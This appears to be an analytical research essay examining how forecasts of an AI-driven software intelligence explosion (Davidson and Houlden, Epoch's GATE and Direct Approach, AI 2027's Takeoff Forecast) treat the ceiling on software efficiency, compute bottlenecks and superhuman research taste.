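The difference between 1.7 and 1.2 comes from an assumption about the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r starts from an Epoch AI study of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They double this figure because better training also makes AI more capable, and raise it to 4 to include post-training. They then lower it to 3 because computation for experiments will stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer get larger scales of hardware on which to find easy improvements.

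For the last step, they assume that software is about 10 OOMs from its limits. If r falls steadily from 1.7 to zero over that distance, it drops by 0.17 per OOM. They expect about three OOMs of progress by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5, to 1.2.

A close enough ceiling would therefore prevent an explosion from starting. If software were only 5 OOMs from its limits, the same calculation would give an r of 0.7 by 2030, and AI research would slow down from the moment AI took it over. At 20 OOMs, r would still be 1.4.

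The simulation loses this connection because it draws r and the distance to the ceiling separately. The distances also don't quite match, because the 6 to 16 OOMs begin at ASARA. Measured from the earlier starting point, the ceiling should be 9 to 19 OOMs away, as it is in the gradual variant, not 10. Applied consistently, the rule would give a median r of about 1.1 for the nearest ceiling in the range and 1.4 for the furthest. Near ceilings would then produce smaller explosions than in the published runs, and distant ceilings would produce larger ones.

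### Caps in other models

Other forecasters have capped software at very different levels. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, first published in 2023, forecasts when AI could transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Its limit on algorithmic progress comes from a poll of Epoch AI staff, with a median of 5.2 OOMs above 2023 methods and an 80% interval of 2.2 to 12 OOMs. The cap has little effect on the forecast's main result. At the model's median rate of about 0.37 OOMs a year, software gains 2.6 OOMs between 2022 and 2029, the median arrival date for such AI, and only about one draw in seven has a ceiling that low.

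Epoch AI's later economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), caps software efficiency by default at 10⁴ times its level at the start of 2025, with a range from 50 to 10⁸. (The heading above the explanation of the cap gives 10⁵ instead.) *GATE* calls the number highly speculative and offers three arguments for it.

The first one estimates the least computation that could train an image classifier on ImageNet. A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke implies that a network needs at least n × d parameters to fit n data points of dimension d smoothly. GATE sets n at 1,000, the number of ImageNet's categories, and d at 40. This gives a minimum of 10¹¹ operations, 10 OOMs below the 4 × 10²¹ that a leading classifier used. But n in the theorem is the number of training examples, and ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million images. With that figure, the same calculation gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁷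 operations, which leaves room for 4.4 OOMs of improvement. Even this isn't a true minimum, because a classifier can be useful without fitting every training image.

The second argument compares AI with the brain. According to GATE, Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff used this comparison and gave a median estimate of 10³⁶ operations to train human-level AI. That is 12 OOMs more than a human lifetime of learning, whereas Davidson and Houlden's figure for ASARA is 4 OOMs more. The brain-based part of the estimate changed by eight OOMs because of a different assumption about AI, with no new information about brains.

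GATE's third argument is that algorithms improved by about 4 OOMs in the decade after 2014 and have a better than even chance of improving by another 4. If so, 4 OOMs is too low for a central estimate of the ceiling.

| Model | Room left for software | Starting point | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | 5.2 OOMs (80% between 2.2 and 12) | 2023 | Staff poll |
| GATE | 4 OOMs (1.7 to 8) | 2025 | ImageNet, the brain and past progress |
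| Davidson's 2023 model, as GATE describes it | 12 OOMs | Computation to train human-level AI | The brain |
| Davidson and Houlden | 6 to 16 OOMs | ASARA | The brain, plus possible gains beyond it |

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the ceiling. GATE caps what the current paradigm of deep learning can achieve, while Davidson and Houlden include any learning algorithm that could run on the hardware. Ord separates these limits, because the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computation. Ord also adds that training data may lack information that some skills require, and that an explosion may stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. A cap of 4 OOMs on neural networks is consistent with a ceiling of 11 OOMs on all software, provided that AI researchers can find something better than neural networks.

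### The shape of the slowdown

The models also differ in how software behaves below the cap. The Direct Approach first calculates efficiency without a limit, v, and then reduces it to l(1 − e^(−v/l)), where l is the limit. When v is a tenth of l, the reduction is only 5%, so software improves at nearly its full rate until the last order of magnitude below the limit.

GATE slows growth from the beginning by multiplying the growth rate by the share of the distance to the cap that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. With a cap of 10⁴, a hundredfold gain covers half the distance and halves the growth rate, apart from any change in research spending or in how hard ideas are to find. After a thousandfold gain, growth is still a quarter as fast as it would be without a cap.

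In Davidson and Houlden's median run, by contrast, the pace three-quarters of the way to the ceiling is less than a thousandth of the initial pace. Halving r halves the pace of software progress if research effort keeps growing at the same rate, as in GATE. But in a software explosion, AI supplies the research effort, so slower software progress slows the growth of AI labour, which slows software progress further.

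Davidson and Houlden warn that their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns could fall steeply early on, perhaps because further gains need enormous experiments, or they could hold up until software is within one OOM of the ceiling. The next table compares these possibilities, with the same median inputs, ceiling 11 OOMs away and starting r of 1.2 in all three rows.

| Path of r | AI progress in the first year | Software gain after ten years |
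|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to zero, as Davidson and Houlden assume | 4.4 years | 7.3 OOMs |
| Stays at 1.2 until the last OOM, then falls to zero | 11 years, reaching the ceiling in under 11 months | 11 OOMs |
| Drops to 0.4 after the first OOM and stays there | 2 years | 3 OOMs |

The shape alone changes the first year's progress by a factor of more than five. If returns held up, as in the second row, Davidson and Houlden's median inputs would produce ten years of progress in one year, an outcome they give a probability of only 18%. A steady fall in returns is a reasonable compromise, but they don't have evidence for it. In the third row, a distant ceiling makes no practical difference, because software gains only 3 of the 11 OOMs in ten years.

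Early measurements of an explosion also couldn't show which row applies, because all three paths start with the same r, and the second and third are identical throughout the first OOM. Ord similarly concludes about explosive growth in general that, once a modeller allows growth curves other than simple power laws, returns over a finite period can't establish whether growth will continue to explode.

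### Running out of experiments

A shortage of experiments is the most likely reason that returns would fall early. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 essay, doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

Davidson and Houlden's second equation includes computation for experiments, but lets labour compensate for it without limit. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1, so doubling labour always raises research effort by a fixed proportion, however scarce experiments become. If σ is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research effort only towards a maximum.

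If labour and computation are equally important at the start, that maximum is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the initial effort. It is twice the initial effort for a σ of 0.5, 16 times for 0.8 and 512 times for 0.9. Small differences in σ therefore have large effects when σ is close to 1.

If research effort could rise to at most 16 times its starting level, software would stall far below the ceilings in the table of caps. Suppose effort jumps to that maximum on the first day, and λ and β keep their median values of 0.6 and 0.25. Progress is at first about five times as fast as before, but effort can't grow any further, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Software gains its first OOM in about nine months but only 2.7 OOMs in ten years, even with no ceiling on software itself. This result is less pessimistic than Erdil and Barnett's but far short of 11 OOMs.

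The outcome then depends on σ, and estimates of it disagree sharply. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more computation per researcher, that suggests the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

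But companies may instead have needed more computation because researchers have to test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones, so each experiment takes more computation as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw computation. The new σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

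Neither number is plausible as it stands. With a σ of 2.58, researchers could keep improving AI without running any experiments. The second estimate depends on data that Whitfill and Wu themselves call coarse. They applied a single ratio of research to training computation, from OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year. This holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant for a whole decade, though that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Their sample has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Davidson and Houlden's σ of 1 lies between the two results, though they didn't derive it from them.

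Davidson has another reply to the bottleneck argument. He and Houlden argue that growing computation hasn't let companies run more experiments at the scale of their best models, because those models have grown too. If these experiments were essential and their number had stayed constant, effective research effort would also have stayed constant, and software progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. The records show no lasting slowdown. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but a weaker one against a σ of 0.8, because companies hired many more researchers over the same period and still had far less than 900 times as much labour.

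Some further evidence comes from interviews with AI researchers for AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates the time between capability levels. Davidson and Houlden report that the researchers expected to work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computation. Davidson and Houlden's equations predict a slowdown of about 50%, so the answers suggest that experiments are, if anything, a little less important than the equations imply. But the researchers were imagining running fewer experiments with the same number of colleagues. The bottleneck would be most severe if they had a thousand times as many colleagues and ran the same number of experiments, a situation nobody has experienced.

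In the discussion of the paper, Davidson gave compute bottlenecks as one reason why r might fall below 1 during ten orders of magnitude of progress, even if it started above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves these bottlenecks out of its model, so its 49% chance of an explosion depends on the assumption that they don't limit progress.

Whitfill and Wu's equations allow one way around the bottleneck. The equations multiply the number of frontier-scale experiments by a factor x, which measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, x is 1,000, and the same hardware supports a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. But if better AI researchers could keep raising x, the supply of useful experiments would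 grow along with the software, even on fixed hardware.

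## Evidence from differences in human research ability

How much more progress better researchers could make with a fixed supply of experiments depends on how far research ability can exceed that of the best humans. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, think it can do so by a great deal. They argue that researchers at the same company seem to differ widely in research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results, and that the best of them don't seem close to any limit.

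### A survey of eight researchers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, it was 3.25 times, a figure the forecast uses to set the speed of research at its later milestones. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the overall figure.

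Eight friends are still a very small sample, and people who know the authors may share their assumptions. The question is also hard to answer, because nobody has worked at a company where every researcher was as good as the best one. Respondents had to judge from their colleagues' records, which depend partly on luck. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled researchers each try ten ideas, and every idea has a 10% chance of working. The median researcher will have one success, and the luckiest will probably have five. If the company then gives more computation to the researcher who looks best, the gap between them will be wider next year.

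Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in salary. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the pay of top researchers at more than ten times that of most of their colleagues, but explains how a small difference in skill could produce such a gap. One researcher's improvement can reach nearly a billion users, and when experiments are scarce, two very good researchers don't make up for lacking a great one. In its hypothetical example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time, and a superstar learns something useful from three of them while a very good researcher does so from two. This 1.5-fold difference in taste could justify an enormous difference in pay. Top researchers may also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many manage teams. The salaries are therefore weak support for a figure as high as 3.25, though they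 don't count against it.

### From a long tail to a thousandfold

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research taste as heavy-tailed, with no sign of an upper bound. They guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. To estimate how far the tail extends, they borrow Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted ten years will probably last about ten more. By analogy, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their more ordinary peers. They call this highly speculative. They suggest that someone searching a thousand or a million Earths might find a person with about ten times the taste of the best researcher alive.

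Human minds are also a tiny fraction of possible minds, and AI could use different learning algorithms or a much larger network. Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times as good as the top human at selecting experiments.

The survey and Lindy's law account for the smaller part of that thousandfold. By their figures, the best researchers have roughly 10 to 30 times the taste of the worldwide median, so going as far again, as Lindy's law suggests, would add another factor of 10 to 30. The remaining factor of about 30 to 100 has to come from the argument about other kinds of minds, for which they give reasons but no calculation.

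The analogy with Lindy's law is also weak. A duration starts at zero, but skill has no natural starting point. The distance already covered is 3.25-fold from the company median, perhaps 30-fold from the worldwide median, and infinite from the average person, who can't do AI research at all. Lindy's law also assumes we have no reason to think we are seeing something unusually early or late in its life. But the best living researcher isn't a randomly chosen point on the way to a limit, because the size of the human brain and the length of a career strongly affect how skilled that person becomes.

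The guess about extra Earths depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.25 times the median's taste. If taste is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the best of a billion researchers would be about three times as good as the best of the 1,000. If the tail follows a power law, which is heavier, the best of the billion would be about 14 times as good. The survey result fits both. Elsewhere in the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a lognormal distribution, which gives the smaller number. A later survey of 12 people for their team's newer model also favours a lognormal, because it found that a standard deviation of skill was worth about as much near the top as across the whole upper half.

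Neither curve shows where the tail ends. Under the lognormal curve, a hard limit only 30% above the best of 1,000 researchers would remove, on average, one person from every 13 companies of that size, which is too few for a survey to detect. The shape of the tail can only rule out a limit that many people have already reached. Adults playing tic-tac-toe are at such a limit, and their results bunch together because nearly all of them play perfectly. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also describes heavy-tailed returns among AI researchers and predicts that they will continue for a while. But it adds that returns could plausibly fall off sharply just beyond the human range, with no sign of this within the range.

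### An AI ahead of the experts

AI systems can provide evidence about skill above the human range if they reach that level. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments every time, on a single H100 chip with at most 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four experts did the tasks under the same conditions, and the best attempt at each task served as the baseline.

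The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as this baseline (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). If an expert needed 23 hours of chip time to reach some score, Opus 5.5 would typically have needed 10. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The baseline is the best of about three people per task, a lower standard than the best researcher at a company. If the experts were typical of researchers at leading companies and taste is lognormal with the survey's 3.25-fold gap, the best of three would have about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. The top researcher at a company of 1,000 would then be about 2.4 times as efficient as the baseline, almost exactly the same as Opus 5.5. So *TasteVal* may show AI reaching the top of the human range, but it is only weak evidence about how much room there is above it.

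Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. At the new pace, a thousandfold gain would take ten more doublings, or two and a half years, but the trend is only about ten months old. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from the same team as the *Takeoff Forecast*, suggests trusting a trend for roughly as long as it has lasted. Another ten months at that pace would bring a tenfold gain. The models' final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, double every 14.6 months and have not accelerated. The acceleration is in how soon models reach a given result, a downward gain in the sense used for software efficiency.

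A thousandfold gain may not even be possible on tasks this small, because it would mean matching 40 hours of an expert's experiments in under two and a half minutes. Even a researcher with perfect taste would still have to run the last experiment. In the sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published, a single complete training run takes about 10¹⁷ operations, probably four minutes or more on an H100. Kokotajlo and Lifland also measure taste by how much it reduces the resources needed for experiments, so a thousandfold gain would mean that the best researchers waste 99.9% of their experimental computation. That is more plausible for a long project with thousands of experiments than for a short one. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that AI might make discoveries people never could, in which case the ratio would be infinite and no longer very meaningful.

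Jaffe and Sherburn directly measured the limit on one part of research taste, the ability to predict experimental results. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeating an experiment with a different random seed changes its score. Models have already closed half the gap between this minimum error and the error from guessing that the last score will repeat. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030.

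The tasks are also easier to learn from than most real research, since each one comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They found no newly invented components in the 540 model submissions they classified. The human submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not require invention, or 40 hours may be too short for it.

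*TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, where AI still seems to be behind humans. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human research communities went on to do, and the AI agents fell well short, even in populations up to 17 times larger. But the comparison measures agreement with people, so an AI with better taste than any human could also do badly on it. The same is true of TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic built from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of research proposals. Anthropic estimates that even other researchers agree with those preferences only about 77% of the time.

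### Chess and Go engines

AI passed the best human chess and Go players years ago, so these games show more clearly what can lie above the human range. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means an expected score about ten times the opponent's. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives the top human rating in January 2020 as 2872 and the rating of the engine Stockfish 8 as about 3300. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish had reached 3652 by April 2026. People and engines have separate rating lists, so the comparison is rough. Taken at face value, the 780-point gap between the 2020 human rating and the 2026 Stockfish rating means that the human would score one point in about 90 games.

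Chess engines also kept improving after they were far ahead of human players. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) puts Stockfish 14 about 200 rating points above the version that AlphaZero beat a few years earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the top engines.

Chess also tests the Lindy argument, but the result depends on which player's rating is the starting point. The champion is rated 372 points above a grandmaster at 2500, so the argument would put the limit another 372 points up, at about 3240. Engines passed that long ago. Starting from a club player rated 1500, the same reasoning gives a limit above 4200, which no engine has come near. The spread of human ratings was compatible with a lot of headroom, but nobody could have used it to estimate how much.

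Redwood Research guesses that the best Go AI anyone could train with 10²⁵ operations would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute beyond the point where AI first beat the best human. It expects such a system to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. AI has also outplayed people in games with hidden information. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with unusually large bets that top players did not use at the time.

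But every position in chess or Go has a best possible result, so there is a ceiling. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play by checking AlphaZero-style agents against exact solvers for two simpler games, Connect Four and Chomp. An agent can win most of its games and still miss the best move in many positions. Nobody has an exact solver for the whole of chess, so we don't know how many rating points are left to gain. They may not matter much, since another 400 points would raise Stockfish's expected score against the human champion only from about 98.9% to 99.9%.

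Research could differ in both respects. An AI can play millions of games against itself and learn the exact result of each one with almost no computation, while a researcher has to use scarce computation to find out whether an idea works. On the other hand, a chess player can't do better than win, while a better research idea may be worth far more than a good one.

### From research skill to software efficiency

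Even if research taste could improve a thousandfold, the ceiling on software efficiency could be close. The ceiling depends on which algorithms exist, while taste affects how quickly researchers find them. For example, no researcher will find a comparison sort that beats the n log n bound. If AI software were only two orders of magnitude below its ceiling, researchers with superhuman taste would reach the ceiling sooner but could not exceed it.

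High research taste in an AI is evidence of a high ceiling on software efficiency only if the AI runs on the same hardware as before, because the AI is then itself an example of much better software. Kokotajlo and Lifland's claim is about AI at the limits of intelligence, and they don't specify how much computation it would need.

Redwood Research guesses that each OOM of effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of skill within a profession, along with three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast. The guess draws on how far successive OpenAI models moved up the human distribution in exams and competitions. Redwood puts the gap between a company's median and best researchers at about 3 standard deviations. If every 3 standard deviations multiply taste by 3.25, a thousandfold gain in taste would take nearly 18 standard deviations, or about 15 OOMs, near the top of Davidson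 and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 OOMs. A ceiling 6 OOMs away would allow only a 17-fold gain, and one 11 OOMs away about 180-fold.

The conversion rate is very uncertain. Redwood estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM from AlphaGo Zero's training, and 2 to 6 from the relationship between brain size and IQ. At 6, a thousandfold gain in taste would take only 3 OOMs. Davidson has also combined the survey's overall figure of 6.25 with Redwood's 1.2, and found that ten times the effective compute would make research about 2.2 times as fast. His own model had assumed four times.

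A better conversion would need several generations of AI software trained on the same amount of hardware, and a measure of taste that still works above the human level. Jaffe and Sherburn provide part of this. Since December 2025, efficiency on their tasks has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with every 15.7 points before then. But larger training runs also raise models' scores on that index, so the share of the gains due to software is unknown. The rate has also just changed more than threefold, so it is a poor basis for extrapolating over another 15 orders of magnitude.

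## Whether AI 2027 assumes a ceiling beyond superintelligence

A milestone forecast estimates how long AI takes to get from one named level of ability to the next, so it can leave out software efficiency and any ceiling on it. The best-known example is the *Takeoff Forecast*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025 as part of AI 2027. In that scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year. The forecast holds training computation fixed, so it can be right only if better software is enough to produce superintelligence on 2027 hardware.

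The calculations in AI 2027 assume that the ceiling on software efficiency lies beyond superintelligence. AI 2027 is less definite in its text, which gives reasons to expect plenty of room for improvement but never estimates the chance that the ceiling is too low to allow superintelligence.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole job of AI research. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that human's lead over the median one. Superintelligence has a similar lead at every cognitive task, measured against whole professions instead of one company's staff.

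For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help or extra hardware. They then divide that time by the progress multiplier, which rises during the step.

| Step | Human-only time (80% interval) | Progress multiplier | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
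| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

In the last step, the multiplier climbs exponentially from 250 to 2,000, which has the same effect as a constant multiplier of about 590. At that rate, 95 years of human research takes two months.

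The multipliers come from surveys and guesswork. For the superhuman researcher, a list of possible speed-ups gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They settled on 25 because two other methods gave 26 and 24. The method that gave 26 starts with the existing researchers working 30 times as fast on the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the computation per hour of thought. Based on informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this shortage to cut the researchers' pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, for a net speed-up of about 7. (The formula in their footnote gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.) Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed-up by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They then reduce the result by about half because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

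The second method starts from estimates by five current and former employees of AI companies, who on average expected a similar workforce to speed up overall AI progress about fivefold. The forecast doubles this to count only software progress, then multiplies by the same 2.5 for skill, which gives roughly 25. For later milestones, the forecast uses its survey's factor of 3.25 for the gap in research taste between the median and best researchers. Two such gaps multiply to about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

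### How the formula gives 19 years

Nobody can observe how long people would take to build a superintelligent researcher, so the forecast extrapolates from an easier step. It assumes the field will have done about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher. Humans alone would then need another 5 years to reach the superhuman researcher, which would increase total research by a factor of 1.5.

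The forecast calls for the same proportional increase each time AI gains as much skill as separates the median researcher from the best. The superintelligent researcher is two of these jumps further up, so total research has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75

The field has already done 15 of those years, which leaves 18.75, or about 19. If the first jump takes x years instead of 5, the formula is

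(10 + x) × ((10 + x)/10)² − (10 + x)

The answer depends heavily on x. Setting x to 1 year gives 2.3, 10 years gives 60, and 25 years gives 394. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for x runs from 1 to 25 years, so varying x across that interval accounts for nearly the whole published range of 2.3 to 380.

The forecast uses the same method for superintelligence. It treats the last step as 1.5 times as large as the one before, which makes it three more jumps. Total research then has to reach 33.75 × 1.5³, or about 114 years, which leaves about 80 years to do. The published median is 95 years because the simulation varies the length of the first jump and the number of jumps together.

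This method assumes constant returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland first assume that 50% more research makes the AI five times as productive, which means r is about 4. They acknowledge in a footnote that r should fall over time, but they expect the effect to be small over short periods, so they leave it out when they calculate the 19 years.

### Where a ceiling could enter

If software could never produce superintelligence on the hardware of 2027, human researchers would never get there, and no finite multiplier on their speed would help. A ceiling would therefore be an infinite human-only time. The forecast's formula can't produce one, because it returns a finite number for any finite inputs. With the median inputs, even an AI 20 jumps above the best human researcher would take humans only about 50,000 years. So no run of the simulation has a ceiling below superintelligence. The forecast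 could easily have included such runs by giving the last step a chance of never finishing, just as it gives the first step a 15% chance of taking no time.

The multiplier on research speed doesn't measure the ceiling on software efficiency. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but recorded earlier, Lifland says that an AI that sped up research a million-fold would transform research today but make very little progress at the limits of algorithmic efficiency. He uses the example to explain a mistake in AI 2027's separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. That forecast assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the pace of progress indefinitely, even as the easy improvements ran out.

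The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because it compares AI with human researchers who face the same remaining problems. But its results then depend on estimates of how long humans alone would take, and Lifland calls the difficulty of making these estimates the method's biggest weakness. Kokotajlo supplied ideas for some of them, and Lifland extrapolated to the rest.

Lifland and Kokotajlo make two adjustments for diminishing returns in the last step. They first put the step's size at 1.25 times that of the previous step, then raised it to 1.5. (They attribute this to r "increasing", but a rising r would make the step easier, so they presumably mean decreasing.) With median inputs, the change lengthens the step from 59 human-only years to 80. They also limit the multiplier's rise to 8-fold, to 2,000. At the earlier rate, 1.25 steps would raise it about 18-fold, to more than 4,000.

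Together, the adjustments imply that r falls from about 2.8 in the second step to 1.7 in the third. Because r is still above 1, the median run is speeding up when it reaches superintelligence. A ceiling just above that level would have lowered r much further by then.

The long tail does more to represent a possible stall. The number of human-only years grows exponentially with the size of the last step, which has an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5 times the size of the previous step. If the first jump takes 25 years and the last step is about three times as large as the one before, the total is a million human-only years. Even with the multiplier between 250 and 2,000, that is about 1,700 calendar years.

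Such runs are fairly common. If the inputs vary independently, the published distributions reproduce the median of 95 years almost exactly. The last step then takes more than ten calendar years in about one in five runs and more than a century in about one in seven. These runs have effectively hit a ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the million-year figure probably too high, but think it conceivable that, without more computation for training, progress would slow dramatically before superintelligence. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch saw less risk of a stall in the previous step. Their upper estimate for it was 27 human-only years, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's was 380.

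The tail comes from uncertainty about how quickly improvements get harder to find, not from an estimate of the best possible software. The one-in-seven share is a by-product of two wide guesses. Nobody chose it as the probability that software improvements run out, though it could still be about right.

### What Kokotajlo and Lifland say about limits

The forecast answers the objection that the progress multiplier has to level off somewhere, perhaps below 1,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it must level off, although their scenario has it reach 1,000,000 by 2035. They say they are very uncertain about where and put little effort into estimating it, because the story would be much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000.

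The arithmetic in AI 2027 supports this. If the multiplier rose as before but stopped at 1,000, half the value AI 2027 gives for superintelligence, the last step would take only about three days longer. If it stopped at 25, the second and third steps would together take four and a half years. That would change the scenario greatly, but AI would still reach superintelligence.

However, the claim that the ceiling's height hardly matters is true only if the ceiling is a limit on speed. If the multiplier levels off because experiments take time, AI can keep getting more capable. But if the cause is that no software on that hardware can choose experiments much better than the best human, the superintelligent researcher never arrives, since its definition requires greater skill.

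Kokotajlo and Lifland respond to the objection that software may already be near its fundamental limits once AI takes over research. They think this is unlikely because AI at that point may still learn less efficiently than people do, the range of skill among human researchers suggests that large gains are possible beyond the best of them, and the brain has known inefficiencies. They also call GATE's default cap of four orders of magnitude "far too low" and point out that Davidson's 2023 model allowed twelve.

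The assumption is implicit in the formula, but AI 2027 states and defends it in the text. All three reasons suggest that software will have room to improve after AI takes over research, but none alone shows that there is enough room to reach superintelligence. The first also means that more software progress is needed, since an AI that learns less efficiently than people has further to go.

AI 2027 claims that research taste can improve at least a thousandfold beyond the top human. Getting from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence takes five jumps of 3.25x each, or about a 360-fold improvement. The claimed minimum is therefore less than three times what is required, which leaves room for about one more jump. AI 2027 also states no hardware budget for the thousandfold improvement, while the takeoff has to happen on the chips of 2027.

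Kokotajlo and Lifland don't think orders of magnitude of efficiency are the best measure of the room for improvement. They argue that new methods may eventually reach abilities that old ones could never have reached with any amount of computation or data. In that case, the gain would be infinite if measured by how far the old methods would have to be scaled up to match the new ones, and a cap of 4 or 12 orders of magnitude would be hard to interpret. This is a good reason to forecast abilities directly, but it doesn't remove the ceiling, because a fixed set of chips still has a best possible program, which may or may not be superintelligent.

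### How much room superintelligence needs

The five jumps can be compared with other forecasters' ceilings, but the units differ. If each jump multiplies the value of research labour by 3.25, the five together multiply it by about 360, or 2.6 OOMs. If each multiplies it by 5, the figure behind the forecast's r of 4, the total is about 3,100, or 3.5 OOMs. The published multipliers rise only 80-fold, from 25 to 2,000, because of rounding and the downward adjustment in the last step.

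The forecast's 2.6 to 3.5 OOMs measure how much faster research goes, whereas Davidson and Houlden's ceiling of 6 to 16 OOMs measures how much computation better software could replace. A tenfold gain in software efficiency may speed up research by much more or much less than tenfold, so comparing the two ranges doesn't show that software has plenty of room to improve.

Davidson and Houlden's equations provide one way to convert research speed-ups into OOMs of progress towards their ceiling. With their median inputs, AI labour has to grow about tenfold to double the pace of research, so a 360-fold speed-up takes 8.5 OOMs of labour. Each OOM towards the ceiling represents a year of AI progress, which in their simulation brings eight doublings of labour, or 2.4 OOMs. The five jumps therefore use up 3.5 OOMs of room if each speeds up research 3.25-fold, and 4.8 if each speeds it up fivefold.

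Other conversions measure the jumps in terms of human skill. Redwood Research puts a company's best researchers about 3 standard deviations above its median ones, so five jumps equal 15 standard deviations. Its main guess is that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, so five jumps take 12.5 OOMs. Its alternatives of 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM give between 2.5 and 7.5 OOMs. The median settings of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the newer model from Kokotajlo and Lifland's team, imply that ten times the effective compute improves research taste about 1.8-fold. The model puts the gap between median and top researchers at 3.7-fold, so each jump takes about 2.3 OOMs and five take 11.5.

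| Conversion | OOMs of software needed for five jumps | Share of Davidson and Houlden's ceilings that are too low |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's growth equations | 3.5 to 4.8 | None |
| Redwood Research, from Go and IQ | 2.5 to 7.5 | None to 15% |
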